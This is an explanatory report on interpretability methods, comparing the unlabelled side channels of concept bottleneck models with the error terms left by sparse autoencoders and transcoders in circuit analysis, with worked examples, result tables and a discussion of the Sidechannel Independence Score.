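# Side channels in concept bottleneck models and error terms in sparse-dictionary circuit analysis: what each leaves unexplained

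## What does it mean to explain only part of a neural network?

A neural network is a series of calculations that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a species name or the next word. Training adjusts the numbers used in these calculations, often many millions of them, but nobody assigns a meaning to any one of them. Interpretability research tries to give them meaning after training, or to build it in from the start, so that a person can check how the network produced an output.

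Two common approaches explain only part of a neural network in terms a person can understand. Concept bottleneck models have human-named concepts built into the network before training. With sparse dictionaries, researchers look for patterns that a person can name in the internal numbers of a network that is already trained. Some of what the network uses doesn't fit the readable terms in either approach, and researchers often keep it as uninterpreted numbers because the output would get worse without it.

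### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts from the input, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. The idea predates modern deep learning, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into such a model. One of the paper's two test cases was grading knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3.

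An ordinary network predicts the grade directly from the X-ray image. A concept bottleneck model does this in two parts. The first part, g, turns the image x into scores for ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space. The second part, f, turns those scores into a predicted grade, ŷ = f(g(x)). Since f receives only the ten scores, the image can affect the grade only through them. Training requires X-rays with both concept labels and a grade from radiologists. After training, the model needs only the image.

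Suppose the model gives a high score for bone spurs and predicts severe arthritis, but a radiologist notices that the spur is an artefact of the image. She can make an intervention by overwriting that one score, and f then computes a new grade from the corrected list. Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted scores with the recorded labels. Correcting just two concepts cut the typical error (the root mean square error) from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

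The same operation also yields an explanation. If lowering the spur score lowers the predicted grade, the spur score contributed to the grade. This claim is about a number inside the model, so it does not imply that removing a spur from the knee would change the disease.

Corrections help only when each score measures the concept it is named after. Koh and colleagues trained one X-ray model with heavy weight on the grade and little on the concepts, and supplying the true concept values made its error slightly larger. A score can also carry information about things other than its named concept, a problem known as leakage.

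### Why the list of concepts is rarely complete

Knee X-rays suit concept models because radiologists already use these concepts to assign the grade. The concept models did at least as well as an ordinary network on this task, with errors between 0.418 and 0.435, compared with 0.441 for the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also tested a harder task, naming the species in 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird through 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Their best concept model misidentified 19.9% of the test photographs, and the ordinary network 17.5%.

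A concept list is incomplete when it lacks information that the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales. Formally, a list is complete when I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, where Y is the answer, X the input and C the concepts. This quantity measures how much the input still reveals about the answer once all the concepts are known. If it is well above zero, a strict bottleneck discards information that would have improved the answer.

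Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept sets are the norm. Labelling every training example with many concepts is expensive, and it is hard to predict which concepts a task will require. Automatic methods for proposing concepts reduce the labour, but the resulting models still tend to perform worse than opaque networks in the methods' own published evaluations. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, also say that a complete list of concepts is often infeasible and that the loss of accuracy is inevitable.

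Leaving out concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) deliberately shortened the concept lists of two image collections, one of birds and one of 50 kinds of animal. They compared a strict bottleneck, which passes on only yes-or-no concepts, with an ordinary network. As a reference, they also trained a linear classifier on the true concept labels, without the images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

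| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict concept bottleneck | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

The last row shows that even nine perfectly known concepts support only 76.2% accuracy on the animals, so the short list itself limits the model. On the birds, 22 perfectly known concepts would support 84.9%, but the bottleneck reached only 47.9%. Much of that gap must come from mistakes in the predicted concepts, which probably do more harm when there are few other concepts to offset them.

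The 100% for the full bird list needs some caution because it depends on how the labels were made. Koh and colleagues considered the original annotations noisy and replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow photograph is labeled "black wings", even if the wings are hidden. Each species therefore has its own fixed pattern of 112 labels, which can be used to identify it.

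Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, used the original annotations of the same bird collection, which describe each photograph separately. These agree with the majority-vote labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. The best classifier they trained on the original annotations named the right species 37.5% of the time. They do not regard this as a strict upper limit, because a single crowdworker labelled each photograph and some labels are wrong.

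Marcou and colleagues treat the full list of bird concepts as complete, while Saralajew and colleagues treat it as incomplete. Whether it is complete depends on whether a concept such as "black wings" describes the species or what the photograph shows. If a concept should be something a person can check in the image, the second reading is more useful, and the standard benchmark for concept models then has an incomplete set of concepts.

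The usual remedy is a side channel, an unlabelled path from the input to the answer that bypasses the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a model with 22 bird concepts and 500 unlabelled units. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a strict bottleneck with the same concepts.

With a side channel, the 22 concept scores no longer contain everything the answer depends on. In the extreme case that Debot and Marra describe, the answer could come from the side channel alone. Koh and colleagues had already suggested a side channel in 2020 and noted another drawback. The side channel may carry its own version of a concept, in which case changing the concept's score would not cleanly correct it. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful. When the list of concepts is incomplete, a strict bottleneck explains no more than those concepts allow, and it gives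 much worse answers.

### Finding features in a finished network

A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text and normally has no layer of named concepts, so any explanation has to come after training. One option is to search the network for concepts a person already has in mind. Koh and colleagues tried this on their ordinary X-ray network with linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a concept from the network's internal numbers. The best probe had an average error of 0.68, against 0.53 for the concept scores of a bottleneck model. A network that never had to represent a concept may not hold it in an easily readable form.

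Concept bottleneck models start with concepts that people have already named, whereas sparse dictionaries first learn recurring patterns from the numbers a network computes, and researchers name those patterns later. Knowing a little about the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, makes it easier to follow how sparse dictionaries work.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it produces lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. One of these lists, the residual stream, runs through the whole network, and each layer reads from it and adds its own result to it. A course page of the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credits the idea to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Within a layer, attention components move information between tokens.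 A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately through a large set of simple units called neurons.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small artificial networks can represent more features than they have dimensions if few features are active at a time, although the features then interfere with each other somewhat. They called this superposition, and it is one proposed reason why single neurons are hard to interpret.

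A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It is a separate, smaller-purpose network that researchers train on the activations of the network under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one fixed direction for each active feature. The result rarely matches the original exactly, and the difference is the error term:

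a = Σᵢ xᵢdᵢ + error

Here, a is the true activation vector, xᵢ is the strength of feature i on this input, and dᵢ is feature i's direction. The equation always holds because the error term is defined as whatever makes the two sides equal.

An error term can be small and still matter to later layers. Suppose a layer outputs the vector (4, 3, 1). One feature has the direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 4, and another has the direction (0, 1, 0) and strength 2.5. Together they rebuild (4, 2.5, 0) and leave an error of (0, 0.5, 1). That error is only about 5% of the squared length of the original vector, but a later layer that responds only to the third number would receive its whole signal from the error.

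A transcoder has the same components as an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so a in the formula is now that output. An SAE describes the network's state at one point, whereas a transcoder can replace one of the network's computing steps. This makes transcoders suitable for tracing how one feature leads to another.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error together with a penalty on feature activity. More active features would usually reduce the error but make the explanation longer. The largest dictionaries had 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and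 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. Roughly a hundred features are active on any one token.

Ameisen and colleagues gave the small model the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, N. The model continued with "DAG". In their analysis, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" strengthened features for writing their first letters, which in turn strengthened a feature for the output "DAG". These features play the role that bone spurs and joint space play in the X-ray model, although nobody listed them before training. To match the model's exact activations on a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the error back as a separate term with no interpretation.

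Espinosa Zarlenga sees both fields as trying to tie each concept to a known component of the network's representation. But the parts they leave unexplained arise differently. Training shapes a side channel to improve the answer, while an error term is what remains after subtracting the dictionary's reconstruction from the network's activation.

### Three meanings of "residual"

The literature uses one word for three different things, and two of them can occur in the same discussion of a transformer.

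- In work on concept models, "residual" often means the side channel. Marcou and colleagues use it this way, and Debot and Marra mention "sidepath" as another name.
- In work on transformers, the residual stream is the running vector to which the layers add their results. It is an ordinary part of the network and has nothing to do with a side channel.
- In statistics, a residual is the difference between a measured value and a fitted one. The error term of an SAE or transcoder is a residual in this sense.

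Confusing the error term with the residual stream matters in practice because the stream carries both explained and unexplained information. When a transcoder replaces an MLP layer, its error term and the sum of its features are both added to the stream. Saying that information "is in the residual" could therefore mean that the explanation leaves it out, or only that it is somewhere in the residual stream.

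In this report, a "side channel" is the unlabelled path in a concept model, and an "error term" is the true activation minus its reconstruction. To keep these terms distinct, the report uses "residual" only in "residual stream". The explained part of a model consists of the concepts or features a person is meant to read and their links to the output. The unexplained remainder is whatever a method keeps but does not interpret, whether a side channel or an error term.

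If a radiologist lowers the bone-spur score in a model with a side channel, the grade may not change. Spurs may have had little influence on this grade, or the side channel may carry the same information and outweigh her correction. Similarly, if someone examines a language model and finds no feature for a particular kind of reasoning, the error term might still contain it. To settle such cases, we need to know how much of the computation the explained part leaves out and what we can conclude about the whole model from the part we can read.

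## How do a side channel and an error node enter the computation?

A side channel and an error term both add numbers to a computation that have no name a person could check. A side channel is trained as part of a concept model. An error term appears only when researchers rewrite a finished network in terms of learned features, and where it enters the computation depends on how they rewrite the network.

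### A general form for models with a side channel

Debot and Marra describe every model of this kind with three functions. One predicts the concepts c from the input x, another computes the side channel z from the same input, and a third computes the answer y from c and z together. Written with probabilities, the model is:

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c,z)

The sum runs over every combination of concept values and side-channel values. Each term is the probability of the answer y given that combination, multiplied by the probability of the combination given the input.

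In many models, the network outputs a single list of concept scores, ĉ, and a single side-channel vector, ẑ, for each input. The sum then has only one term, and the formula becomes p(y|x) = p(y|ĉ,ẑ). A strict bottleneck is the special case in which y does not depend on z.

Because c and z come from the same input, z can repeat information that the concepts already carry. The formula doesn't prevent this or limit z's influence on the answer. In practice, the amount of repetition and influence depends largely on what kind of object z is and how the model combines it with the concepts.

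### From a simple sum to a choice of rules

The simplest way to combine the concepts with a side channel is to add their scores. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with a trained image network. For each concept, they take example images with and without it and find the direction in the network's internal numbers that best separates the two groups. A new image's position along that direction is its score for that concept. A linear formula, g, then turns the concept scores into a score for each possible answer.

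If the concepts are not enough, they keep all of this fixed and train a second linear formula, r, on the network's full internal vector f(x). The final score is:

score = g(concept scores) + r(f(x))

Here r is the side channel, which learns to correct g's errors. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, g alone reached 52.0% accuracy with 170 visual concepts. Adding r raised this to 68.0%, close to the original network's 70.1%.

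The two scores are only added, so raising a concept score changes the total by the same amount whatever r contributes. This fits a result in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), which tested the same additive design as a baseline. The side channel slightly improved average performance but did not significantly change how steeply performance rose as the researchers corrected more concepts. A large enough score from r can still prevent a correction from changing the answer.

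The Concept Residual Model combines the concepts and the side channel before the last step. A single neural network receives the concept scores and the side channel, a vector of unlabelled values, and computes the answer from both. How much a concept affects the answer can then depend on the side channel. In the X-ray example, the network might give weight to bone spurs only when one of the unlabelled values is high, so no single number would describe how much bone spurs matter.

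Debot and Marra trace this design to *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021). Mahinpei and colleagues point out that such extra units have to be trained jointly with the task, because the missing concepts have no labels. Yuksekgonul and colleagues can train their concept part first, but r still learns from the task.

*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes two variants that differ only in how a connection around the concept layer rejoins the main path. CBM-Res adds the two vectors before the output layer, and CBM-Skip concatenates them. The output layer can weight the concept path and the side path separately in CBM-Skip, but not in CBM-Res, where it receives only their sum.

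Concept embedding models attach a piece of the side channel to each named concept. For concept i, the network computes two vectors from the input, one for the case that the concept is present and one for the case that it is absent. The concept score cᵢ decides how to mix them:

zᵢ = cᵢ · (presence vector) + (1 − cᵢ) · (absence vector)

A bone-spur score of 0.8 would produce a mixture of 80% presence vector and 20% absence vector. The model joins the mixtures for all concepts into one vector, and a neural network computes the answer from it.

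Setting the bone-spur score to 1 makes the model use only the presence vector. But the model computes that vector from the X-ray, so two patients with a score of 1 can still have different vectors. Debot and Marra therefore count the vectors as a side channel, even though each one belongs to a named concept.

A side channel can also select among readable rules. The Concept Memory Reasoner learns a set of logic rules during training. For each input, its side channel assigns every rule a probability, and the model applies the rules to the predicted concepts. Here the sum in the general formula has many terms.

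Suppose such a model grades X-rays with two rules. Rule A predicts severe arthritis if there are bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and rule B predicts it if there are bone spurs. For one patient, the model gives bone spurs a probability of 0.9 and narrowing a probability of 0.5. Treating the two concepts as independent, rule A predicts severe arthritis with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and rule B with probability 0.9. The side channel then makes a large difference:

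| Probability of rule A | Probability of rule B | Probability of severe arthritis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54 |

The concepts and the rules are the same in both rows. A radiologist could read either rule and agree with it, but she would still not know why the model selected it for this patient.

Debot and Marra make a similar objection to the Deep Concept Reasoner, whose side channel constructs a new rule for each input. If all five concepts are present, the rules "yes if all five are present", "yes if the first is present" and "always yes" all give the right answer, though the last doesn't use the concepts. They conclude that a side channel is still uninterpretable when it takes the form of a logic rule, because nobody has tied the choice of rule to a human meaning.

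### Why a complete list of concepts may not be enough

Researchers usually add a side channel because the concept list lacks information. Debot and Marra give a small example in which the list is complete but a linear model still needs a side channel.

Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, a relation called exclusive or (XOR). Once both concepts are known, the input adds no information about the answer, so the list of concepts is complete in the sense defined earlier.

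A linear model computes the score w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and answers "yes" when the score is positive. To be right in all four cases, it would have to meet four conditions:

- With neither concept present, b < 0.
- With only the first present, w₁ + b > 0.
- With only the second present, w₂ + b > 0.
- With both present, w₁ + w₂ + b < 0.

Adding the conditions for the two "yes" cases gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding those for the two "no" cases gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no choice of weights works.

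We now add two side-channel units to the model. z₁ is 1 when only the first concept is present, and z₂ is 1 when only the second is present.

| c₁ | c₂ | z₁ | z₂ | z₁ + z₂ − 0.5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no |

The linear model now gets every case right while putting no weight on the concepts themselves. Its side channel contains only combinations of the two concepts. So a model can use its side channel heavily even when no concept is missing, because the formula that combines the concepts may be too limited for the task.

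Replacing the linear formula with a neural network would solve the problem without a side channel. The answer would depend only on named concepts, but a person could no longer easily see how the model combines them. Debot and Marra treat these as separate properties. A prediction has representation interpretability if it depends only on quantities with a human meaning, and a model has functional interpretability if the formula that combines them is readable.

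Logic rules can offer both. A model can compute XOR without choosing between rules if it applies both "the first concept without the second" and "the second without the first" to every input, and outputs "yes" when either holds. The Concept Memory Reasoner can run this way, but in Debot and Marra's experiments its own rule-learning method did not find such a solution for a harder task, adding two handwritten digits. When they supplied rules taken from decision trees, the model became almost perfectly accurate with almost no reliance on its side channel.

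### From a transcoder to a replacement model

An ordinary language model has no side channel in this sense. Its unexplained remainder arises when researchers analyze the model, which Ameisen and colleagues do in several steps.

They begin with a trained cross-layer transcoder. At each layer, its encoder multiplies the residual stream by a learned matrix and sets every result below a threshold to zero. The values that survive are the strengths of the active features. To reconstruct the output of the MLP at layer ℓ, the transcoder adds up the contributions of features from that layer and all earlier ones:

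ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) · a(k), for layers k = 1 to ℓ

Here a(k) is the list of feature strengths at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) contains the directions in which those features write to layer ℓ. During training, the transcoder always receives activations from the original model, so a poor reconstruction at one layer doesn't change its input at the next.

Ameisen and colleagues next build the replacement model, in which the reconstructions replace the MLP outputs and attention works as usual. Reconstruction errors can now build up, because an error in an early layer changes the residual stream that later features take as input. Those features may then receive activations unlike any from their training.

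One test measured how often the replacement model and the original predicted the same next token. It excluded easy cases by using only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the two models agreed on 50% of these prompts. An analysis of the replacement model alone could therefore explain an output that the original model would not have produced.

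### How error terms make the match exact

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt to match the original model more closely. They first run the original model on the prompt and record some of its internal values. They then add an error term to each reconstruction, equal to the original MLP output minus the transcoder's output, so that each layer adds exactly the same vector to the residual stream as in the original run.

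They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed at their recorded values. The attention patterns determine how much each token takes from each earlier token, and the model divides the residual stream by the denominators to control its size. Both normally depend nonlinearly on the stream. Once they are constant, every path from one feature to another is linear, and the only remaining nonlinear step is the threshold that determines whether a feature is active.

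Linearity allows a feature's input to be split into contributions that add up exactly. It also limits the analysis, which covers what attention moved between tokens but not why the attention patterns formed as they did.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used the same construction on five Qwen-3 models, with an ordinary transcoder for each layer. They note that the local replacement model behaves identically to the original only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. If a word in the prompt changes, the researchers have to record new error terms.

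### Reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph represents the local replacement model as a network of nodes and edges. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t gives the direct effect of s on t, not counting effects that pass through other features. For a source feature, the formula is:

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

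Here, aₛ is the source feature's activation on this prompt, and the weight w(s→t) is how much the target's input rises per unit of that activation. Ameisen and colleagues compute the weight by tracing the source feature's write direction along every linear path through the residual stream and attention, then comparing the result with the target feature's read direction. All edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold.

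The earlier example with the layer output (4, 3, 1) also shows how this works for an error node. One feature contributed (4, 0, 0) to the reconstruction and another (0, 2.5, 0), and the error was (0, 0.5, 1). Suppose a later feature reads the residual stream with weights (0.5, 0, 2), and nothing between the two layers alters the signal.

| Source | What it adds to the stream | Edge to the later feature |
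|---|---|---|
| First feature | (4, 0, 0) | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| Second feature | (0, 2.5, 0) | 2.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Error node | (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2 |

The edges add up to 4, the same input that the later feature would get from the true vector. Half of that input comes from the error node, even though the error is small. An error node has no feature strength to multiply, so its edge is calculated from the whole error vector.

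Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten. They then drop the weakest of the remaining edges.

The resulting graph can be readable. Hanna and Ameisen gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model a text ending in "Someone who handles financial records is", and it continued with "an". In the graph, features for "accountant" strengthened features for saying "a" or "an", so the model had apparently represented the profession before it chose the article. To test this kind of explanation, they set such features to zero, and the model became less likely to say "an" where it was correct.

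### Why error nodes have no incoming edges

In an attribution graph, error nodes have edges to features and candidate outputs but no incoming edges. This is due to how the graph is constructed. The error does have causes in the original model, where both the MLP output and the difference between that output and its reconstruction depend on the earlier layers.

To draw an edge into a node, researchers need a formula for how its value depends on earlier nodes. A feature has one because its encoder specifies how the feature depends on the residual stream, but an error node has only a recorded value. To work out what caused that value, researchers would have to analyze the original MLP, which the transcoder was meant to replace because the MLP's calculations are hard to interpret.

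An error node resembles an input token in that paths begin at both. Suppose a researcher starts at the output "DAG" and follows the strongest edges backwards. The trace may reach the word "Digital" in the prompt, but if it reaches an error node first, it stops in the middle of the network, and the graph cannot show which words in the prompt led to that node.

The open-source program *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) has the same structure. It computes the direct effects of features, error nodes and tokens on other features and on outputs, but not on error nodes.

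### Sparse feature circuits give error nodes inputs

An earlier method, introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, does draw edges into error nodes. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters. They trained SAEs on the outputs of its attention components and MLPs, and on the residual stream at each layer. At each of these points, they rewrote the activation x as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term, ε(x).

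The rewriting leaves the value of x unchanged, but features and errors now appear as separate variables in the calculation, so researchers can ask how much each one affects the output. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they leave the original attention components and MLPs in place between these points.

To measure a node's importance, Marks and colleagues compare two similar prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They choose a quantity to explain, m, which in this case is how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" as the next word (the difference between the two log probabilities). The node's indirect effect is the change in m when the model processes "The teacher" with that one node set to the value it has for "The teachers":

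indirect effect = m(first prompt, with the node set to its value from the second) − m(first prompt)

A large positive effect means that the node carries information that the subject is plural. The same calculation works for an error node, except that the researchers swap in a whole error vector instead of one feature's strength.

Running the model again for every node would have taken too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, which describe how m responds to very small changes in a node's value. The simplest estimate multiplies a node's gradient by the difference between its two values. This worked well for most features and errors but underestimated the effects of some nodes in early layers. For their main experiments, they used a slower method that averages gradients at ten points between the two values.

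Marks and colleagues score each edge similarly, by the effect that one node has on m through another. The receiving node can be an error node. The original components are still there, so the method can calculate how an earlier feature changes the true activation and how it changes the reconstruction. The difference is the feature's effect on the error. An error vector has as many numbers as the activation, so tracking each one separately would take a lot of computation. Marks and colleagues first weight the numbers by their effect on m, so a single gradient calculation is enough.

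Marks and colleagues define the error as the activation minus its reconstruction, and they hold it fixed while they calculate a feature's effect. Suppose an activation is 10, its reconstruction is 8 and the error is 2. If a change in one feature raises the reconstruction to 9, the total rises to 11. If the program recomputed the error as 10 − 9 = 1, the total would still be 10, and every feature would appear to have no effect.

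Researchers score the nodes and edges, then keep those above a chosen threshold. One such circuit has 86 nodes and covers sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" rather than the nearer "managers". The circuit contains features that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, features that detect the start of the relative clause, and several error nodes.

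Marks and colleagues average each node's effect over many examples of this kind of sentence. A feature's average effect is easy to interpret because the feature always stands for the same direction, but an error node can contain a different vector for every sentence. The error node's average effect shows that something at that point in the network matters for the task, but what matters may differ from one sentence to the next.

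Incoming edges let researchers trace a path backwards through an error node to the earlier features that influence it, but the error's contents remain unnamed. Marks and colleagues approximate their edges, while the edges in an attribution graph are exact as long as the attention patterns and normalisation denominators stay fixed.

### How the two remainders differ in structure

The table compares a side channel with the two kinds of error node.

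| | Side channel | Error node in an attribution graph | Error node in a sparse feature circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it exists | In the deployed model | In the analysis | In the analysis |
| How it gets its value | A trained function of the input | True MLP output minus reconstruction | True activation minus reconstruction |
| On a new input | The model computes it again | Researchers build a new graph | The method computes it again |
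| Links from earlier nodes | Traceable in principle | None | Estimated from gradients |

A side channel is part of the concept model, with its own weights, and it affects answers whether or not anyone studies the model. An error term has no weights, and its size depends on how well a particular dictionary fits the language model. If researchers train a better transcoder for the same language model, the error terms change but the language model does not. Two teams could therefore analyse the same prompt with different dictionaries and find different error nodes without either making a mistake.

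Different training goals also shape what side channels and error nodes contain. Side channels are trained on the task loss, the penalty for wrong answers, so training favours any information that improves the answer, including information the concepts already carry. Dictionary training penalises the size of the error but not its effect on the output, so something the answer depends on can remain in the error. The error's contents still come from the language model, which was trained to predict text, and the dictionary's training only determines which part of the activation is left over.

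An operator who doesn't trust a side channel can switch it off. In the additive model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, dropping r gives back the concept model they had trained before adding it. Their CIFAR-100 results imply that dropping r lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points. In models that mix the concepts and the side channel inside a neural network, the answer network still needs a value for z. Debot and Marra replace z with a value that does not depend on the input, such as its average over the training data, and call this bottleneck mode. They can also train a model to give similar answers in both modes, so that it loses less accuracy when the side channel is off.

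Removing the error terms from a language model would mean running the replacement model, whose top next-token prediction differed from the original model's on half of the test prompts. A company could in principle deploy this replacement, and the explanation would then cover every MLP output, but customers would be using a different model. As long as the original model stays in use, whatever the error terms represent remains part of its computation.

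Whether a value is stored or computed matters when researchers change a feature. In Debot and Marra's general form, the side channel z depends only on the input, so correcting a concept does not alter it. The error terms in a local replacement model also keep their recorded values, but in the real language model a change at one layer can alter the errors at later layers. To test their features in the real model, Hanna and Ameisen calculate how the changed feature would alter the transcoder's output and add that difference to the original MLP output. At that layer, this has the same effect as keeping the error fixed, while later layers respond to the change with all their original components.

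### Why an exact match proves so little

Once the error terms are in place, the local replacement model gives exactly the same outputs as the original model on its prompt. This may sound like strong evidence for the explanation, but it follows from simple arithmetic. If the true MLP output is y and the reconstruction is ŷ, the local replacement model passes on:

ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

The next layer therefore receives exactly the same input as in the original model. So does every later layer, because the attention patterns and normalisation denominators also come from the original run. This means the final output must match the original model's.

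The match is exact regardless of the transcoder's quality, even if its weights are random. If a transcoder always output zero, the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs, and the match would still be exact even though no feature explained anything.

Ameisen and colleagues say that the match does not guarantee that both models use the same mechanisms. They compare it to approximating a curve near a point, which can be exact there and wrong further away. To test whether the mechanisms agree, they change features and check whether the original model responds as the graph predicts.

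A concept model with a side channel has no such guarantee. Adding r brought the CIFAR-100 model close to the original network's accuracy. Because it could have failed to do so, the result is evidence that the combined model works. It is much weaker evidence about the concepts, because a model can be accurate even when its answers come from the side channel alone.

To learn how much the explained part contributes, researchers have to separate it from the rest. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) measures how often a concept model's answer stays the same in bottleneck mode. For attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues use a replacement score and a completeness score, which measure how much of the graph's influence comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes.

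## How much of a concept model's prediction comes from its side channel?

To compute the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS), Debot and Marra run a model twice on every input. In default mode, the side channel works as usual. In bottleneck mode, it has the same value for every input. The score is the share of inputs with the same answer in both modes:

SIS = (inputs with the same answer in both modes) / (all inputs)

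Suppose a model labels ten knee X-rays as "severe" or "not severe", and a radiologist has labelled the same ten.

| Patients | Default mode | Bottleneck mode | Radiologist | Same answer in both modes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | severe | severe | severe | yes |
| 4, 5, 6 | not severe | not severe | not severe | yes |
| 7, 8 | severe | not severe | severe | no |
| 9, 10 | not severe | severe | severe | no |

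The two modes agree on six of the ten patients, so SIS is 60%. The side channel changes the prediction for the other four, correcting two and making two wrong. Each mode is right for eight patients, so comparing accuracy alone would not show these changes.

SIS compares only final answers, so it misses changes in confidence. If turning off the side channel lowers the predicted probability of severe arthritis from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer is still "severe" and the prediction counts as unchanged.

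SIS can also be high because one answer is much more common than the others. For example, a model might ignore its concepts, take every answer from the side channel, and answer "not severe" 90% of the time. With the side channel off, it gives the same answer for every input. If that answer is "not severe", SIS is 90% even though the concepts contribute nothing. SIS is therefore more informative when compared with the share of the model's most common answer.

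Debot and Marra deal with a similar problem in an experiment where the model adds two handwritten digits. The model has a yes-or-no output for each of the 19 possible sums. If it answers 7 in one mode and 9 in the other, 17 of the 19 outputs still agree. They count an input as unchanged only if all 19 outputs match.

### How precise is a measured score?

Researchers can only measure SIS on a sample of inputs. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent samples, to limit how far the measured score is likely to be from the true one. For n inputs and a margin of error ε, it states:

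P(measured SIS differs from true SIS by ε or more) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

They give the example of a measured SIS of 60% on 1,000 test inputs and state a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. This interval is too narrow. For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to equal 0.05, which gives:

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n) = √(3.689 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043

The interval should therefore run from about 55.7% to 64.3%. With a margin of 2 points, the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality is about 0.90, so it guarantees only about 10% confidence. A margin of 2 points at 95% confidence would require about 4,600 test inputs. The usual normal approximation gives a smaller margin, but still about 3 points for 1,000 inputs.

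The mistake affects an illustration, not the experiments, but it matters to anyone who uses the formula to decide how many inputs to test. For the ten X-rays above, the margin would be 43 points. The inequality also assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as those the model will later receive, so its guarantee for a score from one hospital does not extend to another.

### What happens when training rewards only accuracy

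Debot and Marra trained five kinds of model on two image collections. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labelled with attributes such as blond hair or a beard. The models had to predict whether a person was labelled "male", "young" and "attractive", using the remaining attributes as concepts. These concepts leave out some of what the answers depend on. In MNIST-Addition, the concepts are the digits shown in the two images, so a model that gets both right has all the information it needs.

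The Concept Residual Model and the concept embedding model both end in a neural network, so they can represent any relation between the concepts and the answer, even with the side channel off. The other three models use readable formulas. The Concept Memory Reasoner and the Deep Concept Reasoner apply logic rules, and a Linear Residual Model takes a weighted sum of the concepts and side-channel units.

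Every model rounded its concept predictions to yes or no before using them, which limits leakage. Without rounding, a model could reach a high SIS by moving information from the side channel into its concept scores.

The models trained only for accuracy had low SIS, even the two with neural networks on the digit task, where they didn't need a side channel. Neither missing concepts nor a limited formula can explain those two models' low scores.

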